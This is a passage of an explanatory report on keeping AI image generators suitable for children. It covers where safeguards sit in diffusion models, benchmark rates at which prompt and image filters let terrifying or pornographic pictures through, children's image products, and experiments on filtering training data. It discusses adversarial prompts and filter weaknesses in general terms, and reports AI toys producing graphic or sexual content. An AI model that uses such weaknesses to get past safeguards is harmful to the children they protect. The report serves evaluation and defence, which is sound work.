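# Keeping AI image generators suitable for children: methods and their resistance to misuse

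## How image generators work and where safeguards are placed

An image generator, also called a text-to-image model, is a program that makes a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney are well-known examples. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the web, that include gore, horror and pornography. Without safeguards, a model trained on such a collection can produce most of the kinds of images it contains.

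Image generators for adults usually ban a list of subjects. This protects children less well, because a picture that breaks no platform's rules can still frighten a six-year-old. Developers now build image generators for children, including Imagination Tool and Stickerbox, and researchers have tried several ways of changing the models themselves. Following one ordinary request through an image generator helps show what each approach can and can't do. Suppose a six-year-old asks for "a knight fights a dragon".

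### From noise to a picture

Most of the well-known open generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Both learn by repairing damage. In training a diffusion model, the software takes a real picture and mixes random noise into it:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises, so the picture gradually turns into noise. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the squared error of that estimate.

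Generation works in reverse. The program starts from pure noise, removes part of what the network estimates to be noise, and repeats. Early steps settle the layout (something large on the left, a small upright figure on the right), and later steps fill in details such as scales and armour. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a safety benchmark for image generators, ran seven models of this general type for 20 to 50 steps each. The starting noise normally differs each time, so the same prompt gives a different picture on every run.

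A flow model replaces a diffusion model's noising schedule with a straight line from the image x_0 to noise ε, x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε, and the network learns to predict the line's direction, ε − x_0. To generate an image, the program starts from noise and uses these predictions to move back toward an image in small steps. The difference between the two kinds of model matters little for safeguards.

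A text encoder splits the prompt into word pieces and turns them into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning in context. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses 77 lists of 768 numbers each. Its encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. The image-making network uses these numbers at every step, giving different words more weight in different regions of the picture. Because the encoder represents meaning and not just spelling, a prompt can lead to a violent picture without containing a violent word. The encoder also associates "fights" with weapons and wounds, because captions about fights often accompany pictures of them.

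On its own this link between prompt and picture is rather loose. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the program exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε(x_t, ∅) + w · [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

With w = 1, the formula returns the ordinary estimate for the prompt, and a larger w moves the picture further in the prompt's direction. If one of the many numbers in the estimate is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.25 with it, then w = 7 gives 0.20 + 7 × 0.05 = 0.55. Over dozens of steps, these larger changes turn a slight tendency towards "dragon" into a picture that clearly shows one.

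The same arithmetic can steer a picture away from unwanted content. If a developer replaces the empty prompt with a description of that content, called a negative prompt, the difference in the brackets points away from the content and towards the knight. Negative prompts are the simplest safeguard that acts while the picture forms.

### One request, five places to act

Before training a model, a developer can remove battle scenes, gore and nudity from the training data so that the model has few examples to draw on. The child's prompt is still accepted, but the picture probably shows a knight and a dragon standing near each other rather than fighting. However, the model can still produce unsuitable images by combining things it learned separately, and a person or classifier has to decide which of many millions of pictures to discard.

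Developers can also change the weights of a finished model. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, and concept erasure alters the weights so that the model no longer draws a chosen thing. With either method, the knight's prompt still produces a picture, but the sword fight is weakened or gone. Such changes can be very selective. PixArt, one of the open models that Zhang and colleagues tested, produced explicit pornography for 21% of the prompts that asked for it and terrifying pictures for 95% of the prompts that asked for those. Zhang and colleagues suspect that PixArt's developers built a constraint against sexual content into the weights. A parent who had checked the model only for nudity would have badly underestimated how readily it produces terrifying pictures.

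At the prompt stage, software can either block the request or rewrite it. A blocking filter may use a list of forbidden words or a classifier trained on unsafe requests. The list that Zhang and colleagues compiled for weapons and conflict includes "fight", "battle" and "sword", so a filter built on it could well block our six-year-old's request. Blocking a harmless request is called over-refusal. A rewriting system would keep the child's idea but make it gentler, perhaps by changing it to a knight and a dragon having a pretend fight in a sunny meadow.

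During the generation steps, a safeguard can use guidance to steer the picture away from blood or terror without changing the prompt. The guidance has to be strong enough to have an effect, but not so strong that a dragon, for example, becomes unrecognisable.

The last safeguard comes after the picture is finished, when a classifier examines it and the service either shows or withholds it. This is the only check on what the model actually drew, including accidents that could not have been predicted from the prompt. It is also the check most likely to make a child wait and then get no picture.

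These interventions lead to either refusal or output shaping. Refusal means declining the request or withholding the finished picture, so the user gets no image. Output shaping means returning a picture whose content or style has been changed to be suitable, whatever the prompt asked for. Filtering the data, altering the weights and steering the steps all shape the output, since the image-making network always produces a picture. A check on the finished picture normally leads to refusal, although a service could generate a replacement without telling the user. Developers who intervene at the prompt can choose either refusal or output shaping.

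Neither refusal nor shaping is simply better. A refusal teaches the child that there is a limit, and perhaps also that rewording the request might get around it. Shaping lets the child keep playing, but it can fail unnoticed because a picture that is only half softened looks like any other.

### Violent, frightening and adult pictures

Violent content shows one character hurting or trying to hurt another, weapons in use, or the resulting injuries. Adult content shows sexual activity, sexualised poses or nudity. Frightening content is harder to define, because a picture can scare a child without showing any injury.

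The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), the UK's film and video regulator, has workable definitions of threat and horror. In its *Guide to Threat and Horror*, threat means that someone is in a potentially dangerous or harmful situation. Horror typically involves sustained suspense and terror, supernatural creatures, gory or disturbing images, or frequent jump scares. The current criteria date from March 2024 and follow a consultation with 12,000 people, according to the BBFC's *Our new Classification Guidelines are here* (2024).

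For the BBFC's U rating, suitable for all ages, any threat must be very mild, the outcome must be reassuring, and the work should be unlikely to unsettle a four-year-old. PG applies the same test to a child of about eight, and scary scenes must not be prolonged or intense. Our six-year-old falls between these two ages. The knight does not rule out a U rating, because the BBFC accepts very mild violence at U where the context justifies it, for instance because the scene is comic, animated or wholly unrealistic.

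The BBFC, for example, rated the animated fairy tale *Puss in Boots: The Last Wish* PG because a large wolf representing Death stalks the hero, who is visibly afraid, and a child who feels for the hero may share the fear. Humour, bright colour, supportive friends and a happy ending kept the rating from going higher. An image generator can't use most of these, because a single picture can't follow a frightening moment with a joke or a happy ending. Any reassurance has to be inside the frame, for example in the knight's expression or in how the dragon looks at him.

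Children's reactions to what they see also depend on their age. In *Fear and the Media*, a review of research on children's reactions to films and television, Joanne Cantor concludes that children of about three to five respond mostly to how a thing looks. By nine to eleven, what it does or could do matters much more. In one experiment, researchers made four versions of a story whose main character was either grandmotherly or grotesque and either kind or cruel. Preschoolers judged her more by her looks, and less by her behaviour, than children of six to ten did. In another, children watched an episode of *The Incredible Hulk*, in which a mild-mannered man turns into a green giant and rescues someone. Preschoolers reported the most fear after the transformation. Older children reported the least then, because they understood that the monster was the hero.

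Fantasy and animation often soften a scene for adults and older children. But *Dealing with fear and media*, a guide from the Canadian media-literacy organisation MediaSmarts, warns that witches, ghosts and monsters can badly frighten three-to-five-year-olds, even in cartoon versions that older children would find funny. Telling young children that a scene is only pretend may not help either. In an experiment that Cantor describes, this instruction reduced older children's fear of *The Wizard of Oz* but had no effect on preschoolers. A safeguard that redraws every monster in a cartoon style may therefore work well for nine-year-olds but poorly for four-year-olds.

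Children don't shift neatly from imaginary to realistic fears. Martin (2019), in *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?*, reviews a study of 219 children with an average age of eight and a half, in which supernatural beings were the most common cause of fright. Martin also reviews a study of 314 Dutch children aged seven to twelve, in which violence between people frightened them most and fantasy least. Kayyal and Widen (2013), in *Monsters and Growling Dogs*, argue that children link both realistic and imaginary dangers with fear from the age of three. However, their 48 participants named the emotion of a character in a story, which doesn't directly measure how much a picture frightens a child.

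Whether nudity is suitable for children also depends on context. The BBFC allows occasional nudity in works rated U if it has no sexual context. Still, a classifier can usually detect a naked body in a picture, but whether a dragon is too scary depends on which child sees it. Adults do not judge this reliably on a child's behalf. Cantor reports that parents typically underestimate how often films and programmes frighten their own children.

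Adults don't agree with one another either. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups of nearly equal size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups. Each person rated about 50 prompt-and-picture pairs, from a pool of 1,000, for harm to themselves and to others on a five-point scale. Each pair received ratings from at least 20 of the groups. Agreement was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Women tended to give somewhat higher harm scores than men, and Black raters higher scores than White raters, while age made almost no difference to scores for harm to the raters themselves.

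The professional alternatives disagreed with one another. Raters trained in safety policy called 24% of the pairs unsafe, and two automatic classifiers called 34% and 25% unsafe, but all three agreed that a pair was unsafe in only 88 cases (9%). Of those 88, 51 came from the 300 sexually explicit pairs (17%) and 21 from the 250 violent ones (8%). A random sample would surely have produced more agreement, because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favoured pairs on which earlier raters had split. The disagreement still matters, because most of the difficult decisions in safeguarding involve borderline cases.

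*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,372 written comments from the same participants. Fear was the emotion they mentioned most, 233 times, and many of those mentions were about pictures the commenter had marked as not harmful. Participants seemed to find nudity more clear-cut to flag than stereotypes. Some described malformed faces as disturbing, although the instructions had not asked about image quality. This matters for a children's product because an innocent prompt can produce a frightening picture if the model draws a face badly. None of the raters in either analysis was a child.

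Benchmarks still have to define what counts as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues studied the usage policies of seven image platforms and technology companies and derived six categories of risk: pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity. These divide into 14 subcategories. "Terrifying content" covers exaggerated, grotesque or distorted figures meant to provoke fear, though the annotators excluded ordinary playful clowns. "Other disturbing content" includes decay, infestation and excreta. Under violence, the annotators counted physical conflict "whether real, staged, animated, or symbolic", so the cartoon knight who could pass at U is a violation here. An eerie but bloodless forest might pass the benchmark and still be wrong for a four-year-old. Because the taxonomy comes from rules for general platforms, a good score is only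 indirect evidence of suitability for children.

It does show how much better existing filters handle nudity than fear. Zhang and colleagues attached several filters to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted the share of prompts for which at least one of two pictures got through and showed the prohibited content:

| Filter | Explicit pornography | Terrifying content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 85.2% |
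| Word list, on the prompt | 2.1% | 22.1% |
| Text classifier, on the prompt | 1.3% | 27.6% |
| Nudity classifier, on the picture | 17.2% | 83.7% |
| Q16, a general harm classifier, on the picture | 83.4% | 25.0% |
| All four together | 0.0% | 18.2% |

The word list has an advantage in this test that it would not have in real use, because its compilers took the words from the benchmark's own prompts. Together, the four filters blocked all the pornography, but even with this advantage they let through terrifying pictures for almost one in five prompts.

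### Who is asking, and how they reach the model

Most children who type "a knight fights a dragon" just want a picture of that scene. The failures that matter for them are images that accidentally frighten them and refusals of harmless requests. A fairly gentle safeguard may be enough because these children aren't trying to get around it.

Some children test limits by typing rude or gory words to see what happens, then trying again with a friend watching. Their attempts are unskilled, but there may be many of them. An adult seeking prohibited images has patience and technical knowledge, and may use adversarial prompts, which are written to get a safeguarded model to produce such images. A system can work very well for children and still do poorly at stopping this adult. Whether that counts as a failure depends on who can use the system and what it could be made to draw.

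People get access to image generators in two main ways. They can use a hosted model only through a company's service, so the company can check prompts and pictures, limit the number of attempts, fix weaknesses quickly and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run or alter it on their own machine, and remove the filters around it. Safeguards in the training data or the weights remain in the downloaded copy, which is the main reason researchers care about them, but further training can change the weights again. A locked-down children's app can also use an open-weight model, in which case the child has hosted access while an adult elsewhere can run the same model without the app's restrictions.

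### Counting failures

The basic measure is the unsafe rate, the share of pictures that a person or classifier judges unsafe when the model is run on a stated set of prompts. Attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce the prohibited content. A model can have a low unsafe rate on ordinary prompts and still have a high attack success rate.

The rate of unsafe pictures depends heavily on the prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, which produced unsafe pictures 32% of the time on average with I2P, the prompt set published with Safe Latent Diffusion, and 74% of the time with the researchers' own prompts. Their main tables instead report the risk ratio, which is the share of prompts for which at least one of two pictures is unsafe. If each picture had an independent 50% chance of being unsafe, the risk ratio would be 75%.

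The choice of prompts can also bias a comparison between models. Zhang and colleagues report that more capable generators tend to be riskier. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest average risk ratio, 92%, against 79% for the much older version 1.4. But they had kept only prompts that produced the intended risky content on Stable Diffusion 3 and another model, FLUX, so those two were bound to score high. HiDream, which was not used to select the prompts, still reached 90%, so the selection probably doesn't fully explain the pattern.

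A generator's measured safety also depends on the detector used to judge its pictures. When Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on pictures known to be risky, Q16 recognised 95% of the terrifying ones but only 11% of the explicit pornography. A specialised nudity detector recognised 98% of the pornography but only 2% of the terrifying pictures, so an unsafe rate based on it would make almost any generator of horror images appear safe for children. The researchers' own judge, a small model that processes both pictures and text, averaged 71% when given only the category definitions and 92% when also given a description of what to look for in each picture.

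A safeguard can also achieve a low unsafe rate by ruining the model, so researchers measure quality on harmless prompts. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two sets of pictures. A separate network converts each picture into a list of numerical features, and the formula compares the averages μ and the covariances Σ of the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID means that two sets of pictures are more alike. Many papers use it to compare generated pictures with photographs. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's pictures for 3,000 ordinary captions before and after adding the safeguard, so their FID measures how much the safeguard changed the output. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt. CLIP turns both into lists of numbers, and the score is the similarity between the lists, often multiplied by 100. A higher score means a better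 match. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 30.97 without a safeguard, 29.83 with negative prompts against four kinds of harmful content, and 25.08 with MACE, a concept-erasure method that gave some of the strongest protection in the comparison.

FID and CLIP score are not much use for judging a picture of a knight that a safeguard has softened. If the child's prompt says "fights" and the picture shows a friendly game, the CLIP score may fall because the safeguard worked. Neither metric measures over-refusal, since a refused request produces no picture, so researchers have to count over-refusals separately.

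Low rates also look different once people try repeatedly. If each attempt fails with probability r, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If a safeguard fails on 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A class of 25 children making four pictures each would make 100 attempts in a morning. Cutting the failure rate to 0.1% lowers the class's chance of a failure to about 10%, but a service that makes a million pictures a day would still have about a thousand failures daily.

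Real attempts are seldom independent. A safeguard may block one prompt every time and fail on another every time, in which case repeating the first gains nothing. A determined adult learns from each failure, so r rises over successive attempts. A hosted service can limit n or close the account, but nobody can do either for a model running on the user's own computer.

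## Imagination Tool and Stickerbox: image makers built for children

A small team that wants to give children an image generator usually can't afford to train one, so it takes an existing model and builds checks around it. *Imagination Tool*, by Meriç, White and colleagues, describes such a system in unusual detail: a web app of the same name that the University of the Arts London and the company Fam Studio presented in 2024. The app generates pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.6. One version asks children what they would design for London in 2050. A child picks a task, such as a new way of getting to school, and answers questions like "What is it?" and "What does it look like?" in separate text boxes. The software joins the answers into one prompt, adds its own words and returns four pictures.

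The questions were originally meant to help children get images they liked. In an early trial with a single text box, children described their ideas abstractly and often disliked the results. The questions probably also help with safety, since a child who is busy designing a school bus has less reason to ask for a battle.

### Banned words, safe words and an adult

The first check looks for banned words. The team started from a public list of more than 1,300 words that someone might find offensive or profane, then removed words such as "fairy", "black" and "asian". Blocking "black" and "asian" would have stopped some children from asking for a picture of themselves.

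The list also included "murder" but not "murders" or "murdered", so the team extended the ban to every word that contained a banned word. That blocked "glass", "burgundy" and "hello", which contain "ass", "gun" and "hell". The team then added a list of safe words. To build it, a program searched a large English word list for every word that contained a banned one, ran each through an automatic profanity checker, and saved those the checker classified as harmless. Imagination Tool now flags a word if it is banned or contains a banned word, unless the word is on the safe list.

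The safe list only covers words from the English word list, so names, slang and misspellings outside it can still cause false alarms if they contain the wrong letters. Children misspell a lot, but the tool suggests corrections and accepts speech, which probably prevents some false alarms.

Individually harmless words can combine to describe a violent scene, so the tool sends the text in each box to Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that automatically scores writing for toxicity, threats, insults and similar qualities. The tool flags text with a toxicity score above 70. Meriç and colleagues chose this threshold by experiment but don't report how many requests it misclassified. Jigsaw designed Perspective for online comments, where a threat usually has a real target. A child who types "a knight fights a dragon" isn't threatening anyone, so a low score is weak evidence that the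 picture won't be violent.

Neither check refuses a request by itself. If either one flags the text, a pop-up opens and an adult facilitator reads the text and approves or rejects it. A strict list is tolerable because a false alarm delays the child by only a few seconds and the child keeps the idea. But the adult approves the text before any picture exists, and the same text can produce a charming dragon on one run and a horrible one on the next. The pop-up also doesn't stop an adult who wants prohibited pictures, since that adult can approve the request, leaving only the safeguards in and around the model.

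### Words the child doesn't type

Once the text has passed, two further sets of words shape the picture. One is a negative prompt, which includes some terms for picture quality ("blurry", "logo") and some for safety ("nudity", "distorted faces"). ChatGPT suggested a few more, including "blood" and "surgeries". A negative prompt can only work through what the text encoder associates with its words, so "hate speech", which is also in the tool's negative prompt, probably does little because it has no particular look, unlike blood.

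The other set describes a style. Children can choose styles from a menu, and the defaults are "hopeful digital concept art", "photo", "bright colours" and "volumetric lighting" (visible beams of light). The tool also adds what the team calls "quality booster" terms, including "Pixar and Disney animation". Some of these boosters also turned out to make pictures peaceful and child-friendly, even when test prompts described violence.

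This probably happens because the text encoder interprets words in context, so mentioning family films affects how the model draws the whole scene. In the training data, captions that mention such films mostly accompany images of bright, rounded characters with no blood. When the style words conflict with the violent words, the style words can have more influence, and the model then draws the knight and the dragon smiling at each other.

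This form of output shaping only adds a few words to every prompt, so it needs no training or second model. It resembles automatic rewriting, in which a language model rewords each request, but is cruder. Its effectiveness is hard to judge because Meriç and colleagues don't report how many violent prompts they tried or what the same prompts produced without the boosters. The negative prompt was presumably active at the same time and may account for some of the results.

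Applying a cartoon style also doesn't change the subject of the picture. MediaSmarts's warning about three-to-five-year-olds applies to cartoon witches too, such as Snow White's stepmother in the Disney film. If the tool changes the subject, a child who asked for a fight and got a picnic may conclude that the tool is broken, or may keep rewording the request until something more exciting appears.

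### What three workshops can show

The team first tested the safeguards informally. They tried to break the tool themselves, and they had ChatGPT write a list of harmful topics with prompts for each. They judged none of the resulting pictures objectionable. They then held three workshops with a total of 27 children aged 8 to 11, who worked in groups of two or three, each with a laptop and a researcher. The researchers saw no harmful or disturbing pictures. There were seven false alarms, all from the word list. One was for "cats and dogs rolling balls to each other", presumably because of "balls".

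A clean record over three workshops still leaves room for a fairly high failure rate. Meriç and colleagues give no count of the pictures, but suppose the groups made 100 requests between them, which at four pictures each would be 400 pictures. If each picture independently had a 0.75% chance of being unsuitable, the chance of at least one unsuitable picture among the 400 would be

1 − (1 − 0.0075)^400 ≈ 95%

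So 400 pictures with no bad ones would be good evidence against a failure rate above 0.75%, but hardly any evidence against a lower one. At 0.75%, a school where 200 children made four requests each, with four pictures per request, would generate 3,200 pictures and could expect about 24 bad ones. The trial's evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because four pictures from one prompt tend to succeed or fail together and so provide less information than four separate attempts would.

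The setting also made the safeguards look more effective. The children had just heard an introduction to AI and AI safety, they had a set task, and an adult sat with each group. Few children would deliberately type something rude in those conditions. The trial therefore can't show what the same children would do at home or how a six-year-old would react to the pictures, and it didn't include a skilled adult trying to get around the safeguards. The tool changed between workshops, so the three sessions didn't test one finished system. Meriç and colleagues are fairly modest in their claims. They write that the approach seems to work "particularly when an adult facilitator is present", and that most developers have no training in how to evaluate such safeguards.

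### When the request is innocent

Most of these checks examine what the child writes, but some of the worst results the team saw came from prompts with nothing wrong in them. Before adding their safeguards, they tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.6 that was supposedly safe for work. It readily drew highly sexualised women in response to non-sexual prompts, and it also drew faces with an eye missing. Meriç and colleagues point out that pictures like these can comply with a commercial platform's rules, since the women are clothed and the faces aren't injured. A word list can't prevent them, because the prompts contain no objectionable words. Imagination Tool's negative prompt deals with them most directly, and its style words may help too.

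Sexualised pictures may not affect all children equally. Adultification bias is the tendency to see Black girls as older, more sexual and more to blame than White girls of the same age. In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, Castleman and Korolova (2025) tested four models for this bias: Meta's image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and Playground v2.5. Every prompt asked for a girl and specified her race (Black or White), her age (10, 14 or 18) and one of three adjectives about her attractiveness. With 20 pictures for each combination, this gave 360 pictures per model. The researchers then recruited 192 people in the United States, balanced by gender and broad racial group, to estimate each girl's age and rate how revealing her clothes were, from 1 to 5. Each picture received six annotations.

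Two of the models showed the bias clearly. In Playground's pictures, the Black girls' clothes scored between 0.5 and 0.8 points more revealing than the White girls', depending on the age in the prompt. When the prompt specified age 18, annotators also judged the Black girls to be about three and a half years older than the White girls. Meta's generator showed smaller gaps, at most 0.27 points for clothing (at age 10) and 2.2 years for perceived age. Stable Diffusion and FLUX showed no significant difference in clothing. Annotators judged Stable Diffusion's Black girls younger than its White girls when the prompt specified age 10, and older when it specified 18.

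The adjectives were loaded, one of them openly, so these numbers suggest how a model responds to loaded wording rather than what a child's ordinary request would produce. The annotators may share the bias the study was trying to measure, in which case part of the gap comes from their judgement rather than the pictures. Castleman and Korolova acknowledge this, and report high agreement between annotators. They also left out Asian and Latina girls because of the cost of annotation, so the image results can't distinguish a bias against Black girls from a broader one against minorities.

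The study still matters for anyone building a children's product. Imagination Tool's designers were surely right to take "black" off the banned list, which lets a Black girl ask for a picture of someone like her. But what she gets depends on the underlying model, and Castleman and Korolova didn't test version 1.6. A single unsafe rate for the whole product wouldn't reveal the problem, so a developer would have to compare pictures of different children made from otherwise identical prompts, and look at age and clothing as well as nudity.

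Refusals did little to help. One of the four models refused some of the most loaded requests but fulfilled nearly equivalent ones far more often. It also seemed to refuse less often when the girl was Black, although the samples were small and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Stickerbox: a picture maker for children on their own

Stickerbox is a small voice-operated sticker printer launched in November 2025 by Hapiko, a Brooklyn company. The child holds down a button and describes a picture, and the device prints it in black and white on paper two inches wide, ready for colouring in. An adult was beside every group that used Imagination Tool, whereas Hapiko (2025) promised hours of independent play with "no adult help needed".

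The safeguards listed on Stickerbox's product page follow much the same order as Imagination Tool's. The system blocks adult or inappropriate terms before it creates anything, and encourages the child to try a different idea. If the request passes, the model draws it in styles meant for children, with further "built-in content filters". Parents can look through past creations in a companion app. It is unclear from the company's description whether Stickerbox also checks the finished picture. That check would matter because the device prints each creation straight away, so the child sees the sticker before a parent reviews it in the app.

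The company also states that Stickerbox needs Wi-Fi to generate new stickers, which suggests that the model runs on a server. If so, the company can fix a filter without recalling devices. But Stickerbox needs no logins or profiles. Unlike a chatbot service with separate accounts for teenagers, it presumably applies the same limits to a four-year-old and a ten-year-old.

The printer itself is a partial safeguard. The company chose black and white so that children could colour the stickers, but this also means that no sticker can show red blood or realistic skin, and two inches leaves little room for detail. Imagination Tool users can pick another style from the menu, whereas Stickerbox users can't get around the limits of thermal paper. These limits don't prevent a face with one eye, but they make the device of little use to an adult looking for prohibited images.

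There is little independent evidence of how well Stickerbox's safeguards work. The product page doesn't identify the image model or give an error rate. A reviewer in Tom's Guide's *This viral AI toy is finally available to buy today* let the children use Stickerbox with "zero supervision and zero worry" because the founders said it had safeguards. Of the 39 customer reviews on the company's page, 90% give five stars, which suggests that customers like the toy but is weak evidence about a failure that might occur once in several thousand stickers.

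In one of those reviews, a buyer whose six-year-old had used the device all day mentioned that the safety blocks seemed to reject certain words, such as "spooky". That is one parent's impression, but it would be expected from a filter that tries to prevent frightening pictures by blocking words. Children often use "spooky" for mildly scary things, such as a smiling ghost or a pumpkin with a hat. A filter that rejects the word blocks all of those pictures, but it doesn't stop a frightening picture whose prompt contains no scary words. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, too, a word list let through far more terrifying content than pornography.

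Stickerbox also describes itself as compliant with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), an American law governing how online services collect and use data from children under 13. The label concerns the child's data and not the pictures, though a parent might take it as a general mark of safety.

### Amazon's rules for AI toys

In December 2026 Amazon began to require sellers to get approval before listing an AI-enabled toy for children, as they must for fire extinguishers and life jackets, according to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026). An approved toy must comply with privacy and design laws and have content filtering, parental controls, and a way for parents to review and delete their child's data. Sellers have to show that these safeguards exist rather than rely on the maker's assurance (Arntz, 2026, *Sex,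 drugs, and knives*).

Talking toys prompted the rules. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026) describes them as robots or plush characters with a built-in chatbot. NBC News tested three of Amazon's best-ranked AI toys in November, and one described historical atrocities in graphic detail. The consumer group PIRG tested seven others and found two that would discuss sex explicitly during a long conversation. As TechSpot reports them, both tests examined what the toys said, and no tester asked a toy for a picture.

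None of the reported requirements mentions pictures either. "Content filtering" could cover them, and "AI-enabled toys" is broad enough to include a sticker printer, but it isn't yet clear how Amazon will apply either term. Rachel Franz of the advocacy group Fairplay told Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, that it "remains unclear" how the company will approve toys in future. Giella names eight brands that had products removed. Stickerbox is not among them, but Miko, which makes a talking robot, is, even though it says that it holds a "kidSAFE+ COPPA" certificate and that PIRG found its safeguards the most consistent. New York and California have gone further and banned the sale of certain toys with chatbots from 2027, New York for five years and California for four. A device that draws but doesn't converse may well fall outside both laws.

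If Amazon did want to test pictures, it would need a different method from that of PIRG's testers, who exposed the two worst toys by keeping a conversation going. An image generator can fail on a harmless request once and then handle it perfectly, so a tester would have to repeat ordinary requests hundreds or thousands of times, have people look at the results, and do it again whenever the maker changed the model or its filters. Such changes can be large. Arntz reports that Kumma, a talking teddy bear that did badly in PIRG's 2025 tests, had better safeguards a year later. An update could just as easily make a toy worse after Amazon had approved it.

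## Two experiments on filtering the training data

Imagination Tool's designers started from a finished model that could already draw the pictures they wanted to prevent. A developer who trains a model from scratch can also remove unsuitable pictures from the training data first. The effect of this filtering is hard to measure, because developers often keep their training data private and any two models differ in many other ways.

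Two experiments provide some figures on filtering training data. One team removed unsafe pictures, and another removed pictures of children, a harmless subject in itself, so that a model would be less able to combine children with sexual content.

### Seven training sets

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same design of image generator seven times, changing only the training pictures. The generator, PRX, is a flow model whose image-making network has 1.2 billion weights. Its training pictures came from a pool of 7.94 million, all made by other image generators such as FLUX and Midjourney. LlavaGuard, a classifier that sorts unsafe pictures into nine categories, flagged 96,000 pictures in the pool, or 1.2%. The categories include violence, nudity, weapons and self-harm, but none is for frightening pictures as such.

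For the sets with a higher share of unsafe pictures, the researchers either duplicated the unsafe pictures or put all 96,000 into a smaller set. Each finished model then made 10,000 pictures, and LlavaGuard judged them:

| Training set | Pictures | Unsafe pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe rate of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe pictures removed | 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| Original pool | 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
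| Unsafe pictures duplicated | 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| Unsafe pictures duplicated more | 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| Random sample of the pool | 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| Smaller random sample | 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| Sample plus all unsafe pictures | 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

Three other classifiers scored the same pictures. Across all four classifiers, the unsafe rate for the fully filtered model ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. But all four gave that model the lowest rate, followed by the model trained on the original pool and then the one trained on the 5% set. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models than for measuring how dangerous any one of them is.

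Among the four large sets, the unsafe rate climbs steeply at first and then flattens. Friedrich and colleagues summarise the results with a formula in which p is the unsafe share of the training data, in per cent:

unsafe rate = 16.6 + 10.6 · p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

At p = 1.2 the fraction equals one half, so a share of only 1.2% produces half of the increase that unsafe training pictures can cause. The formula has four adjustable numbers and the experiment tested only four shares, so the formula describes the measurements but doesn't test a theory. Cutting the unsafe share from 9.6% to 5% lowered the unsafe rate by less than one percentage point, while cutting it from 1.2% to zero lowered it by four. A filter that misses many unsafe pictures may therefore achieve almost nothing on a collection that contains a lot of them.

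Training results also depend partly on chance, so the researchers trained the filtered and original versions four more times each and tested every model with five different sets of starting noise. The average was 17.7% for the filtered data and 21.8% for the original, so the four-point benefit remained. But results varied far more between training runs for the filtered data, with averages from 14.5% to 19.3%, compared with 21.6% to 22.0% for the original. A developer who trains only once could therefore get a much larger or smaller benefit than the average.

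### Separating the share from the number

In most collections, a larger share of unsafe pictures also means a larger number of them, so it's unclear which one causes the harm. The smaller training sets make it possible to separate the two effects. The original pool and one of the million-picture sets contain the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, which make up 1.2% of the pool and 9.6% of the smaller set. The unsafe rate was 20.6% for the pool and 26.2% for the smaller set, though the rates should have matched if only the number of unsafe pictures mattered.

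The opposite comparison keeps the share of unsafe pictures at 1.2% and changes their number. The unsafe rate was 20.6% with 96,000 unsafe pictures and 21.5% with 12,100, a difference small enough to be chance. The rate was higher, at 23.5%, with the set of only 100,000 pictures in total. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that so small a set has too little variety to train a good model of any kind.

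Every model trained for the same number of steps and was shown 25.6 million pictures, counting repeats. About 310,000 of those showings were of unsafe pictures at a share of 1.2%, compared with about 2.5 million at 9.6%. A limitation of this design is that the results may simply depend on how often unsafe pictures come up during training.

To check this, the researchers trained one more model on data with a 0.6% share, for twice as long. By the end, it had been shown unsafe pictures about 310,000 times, as often as the model trained on the original pool. On a smaller test of 4,000 prompts, its unsafe rate was 18.8%, against 20.0% for the original pool, a gap that sampling error might explain. The stronger evidence is that doubling the training barely changed the model's own rate, which had been 18.4% at the halfway point. However, this was a single training run, and the largest set in the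 experiment had under nine million pictures, while commercial collections can contain billions.

### Harmless and adversarial prompts

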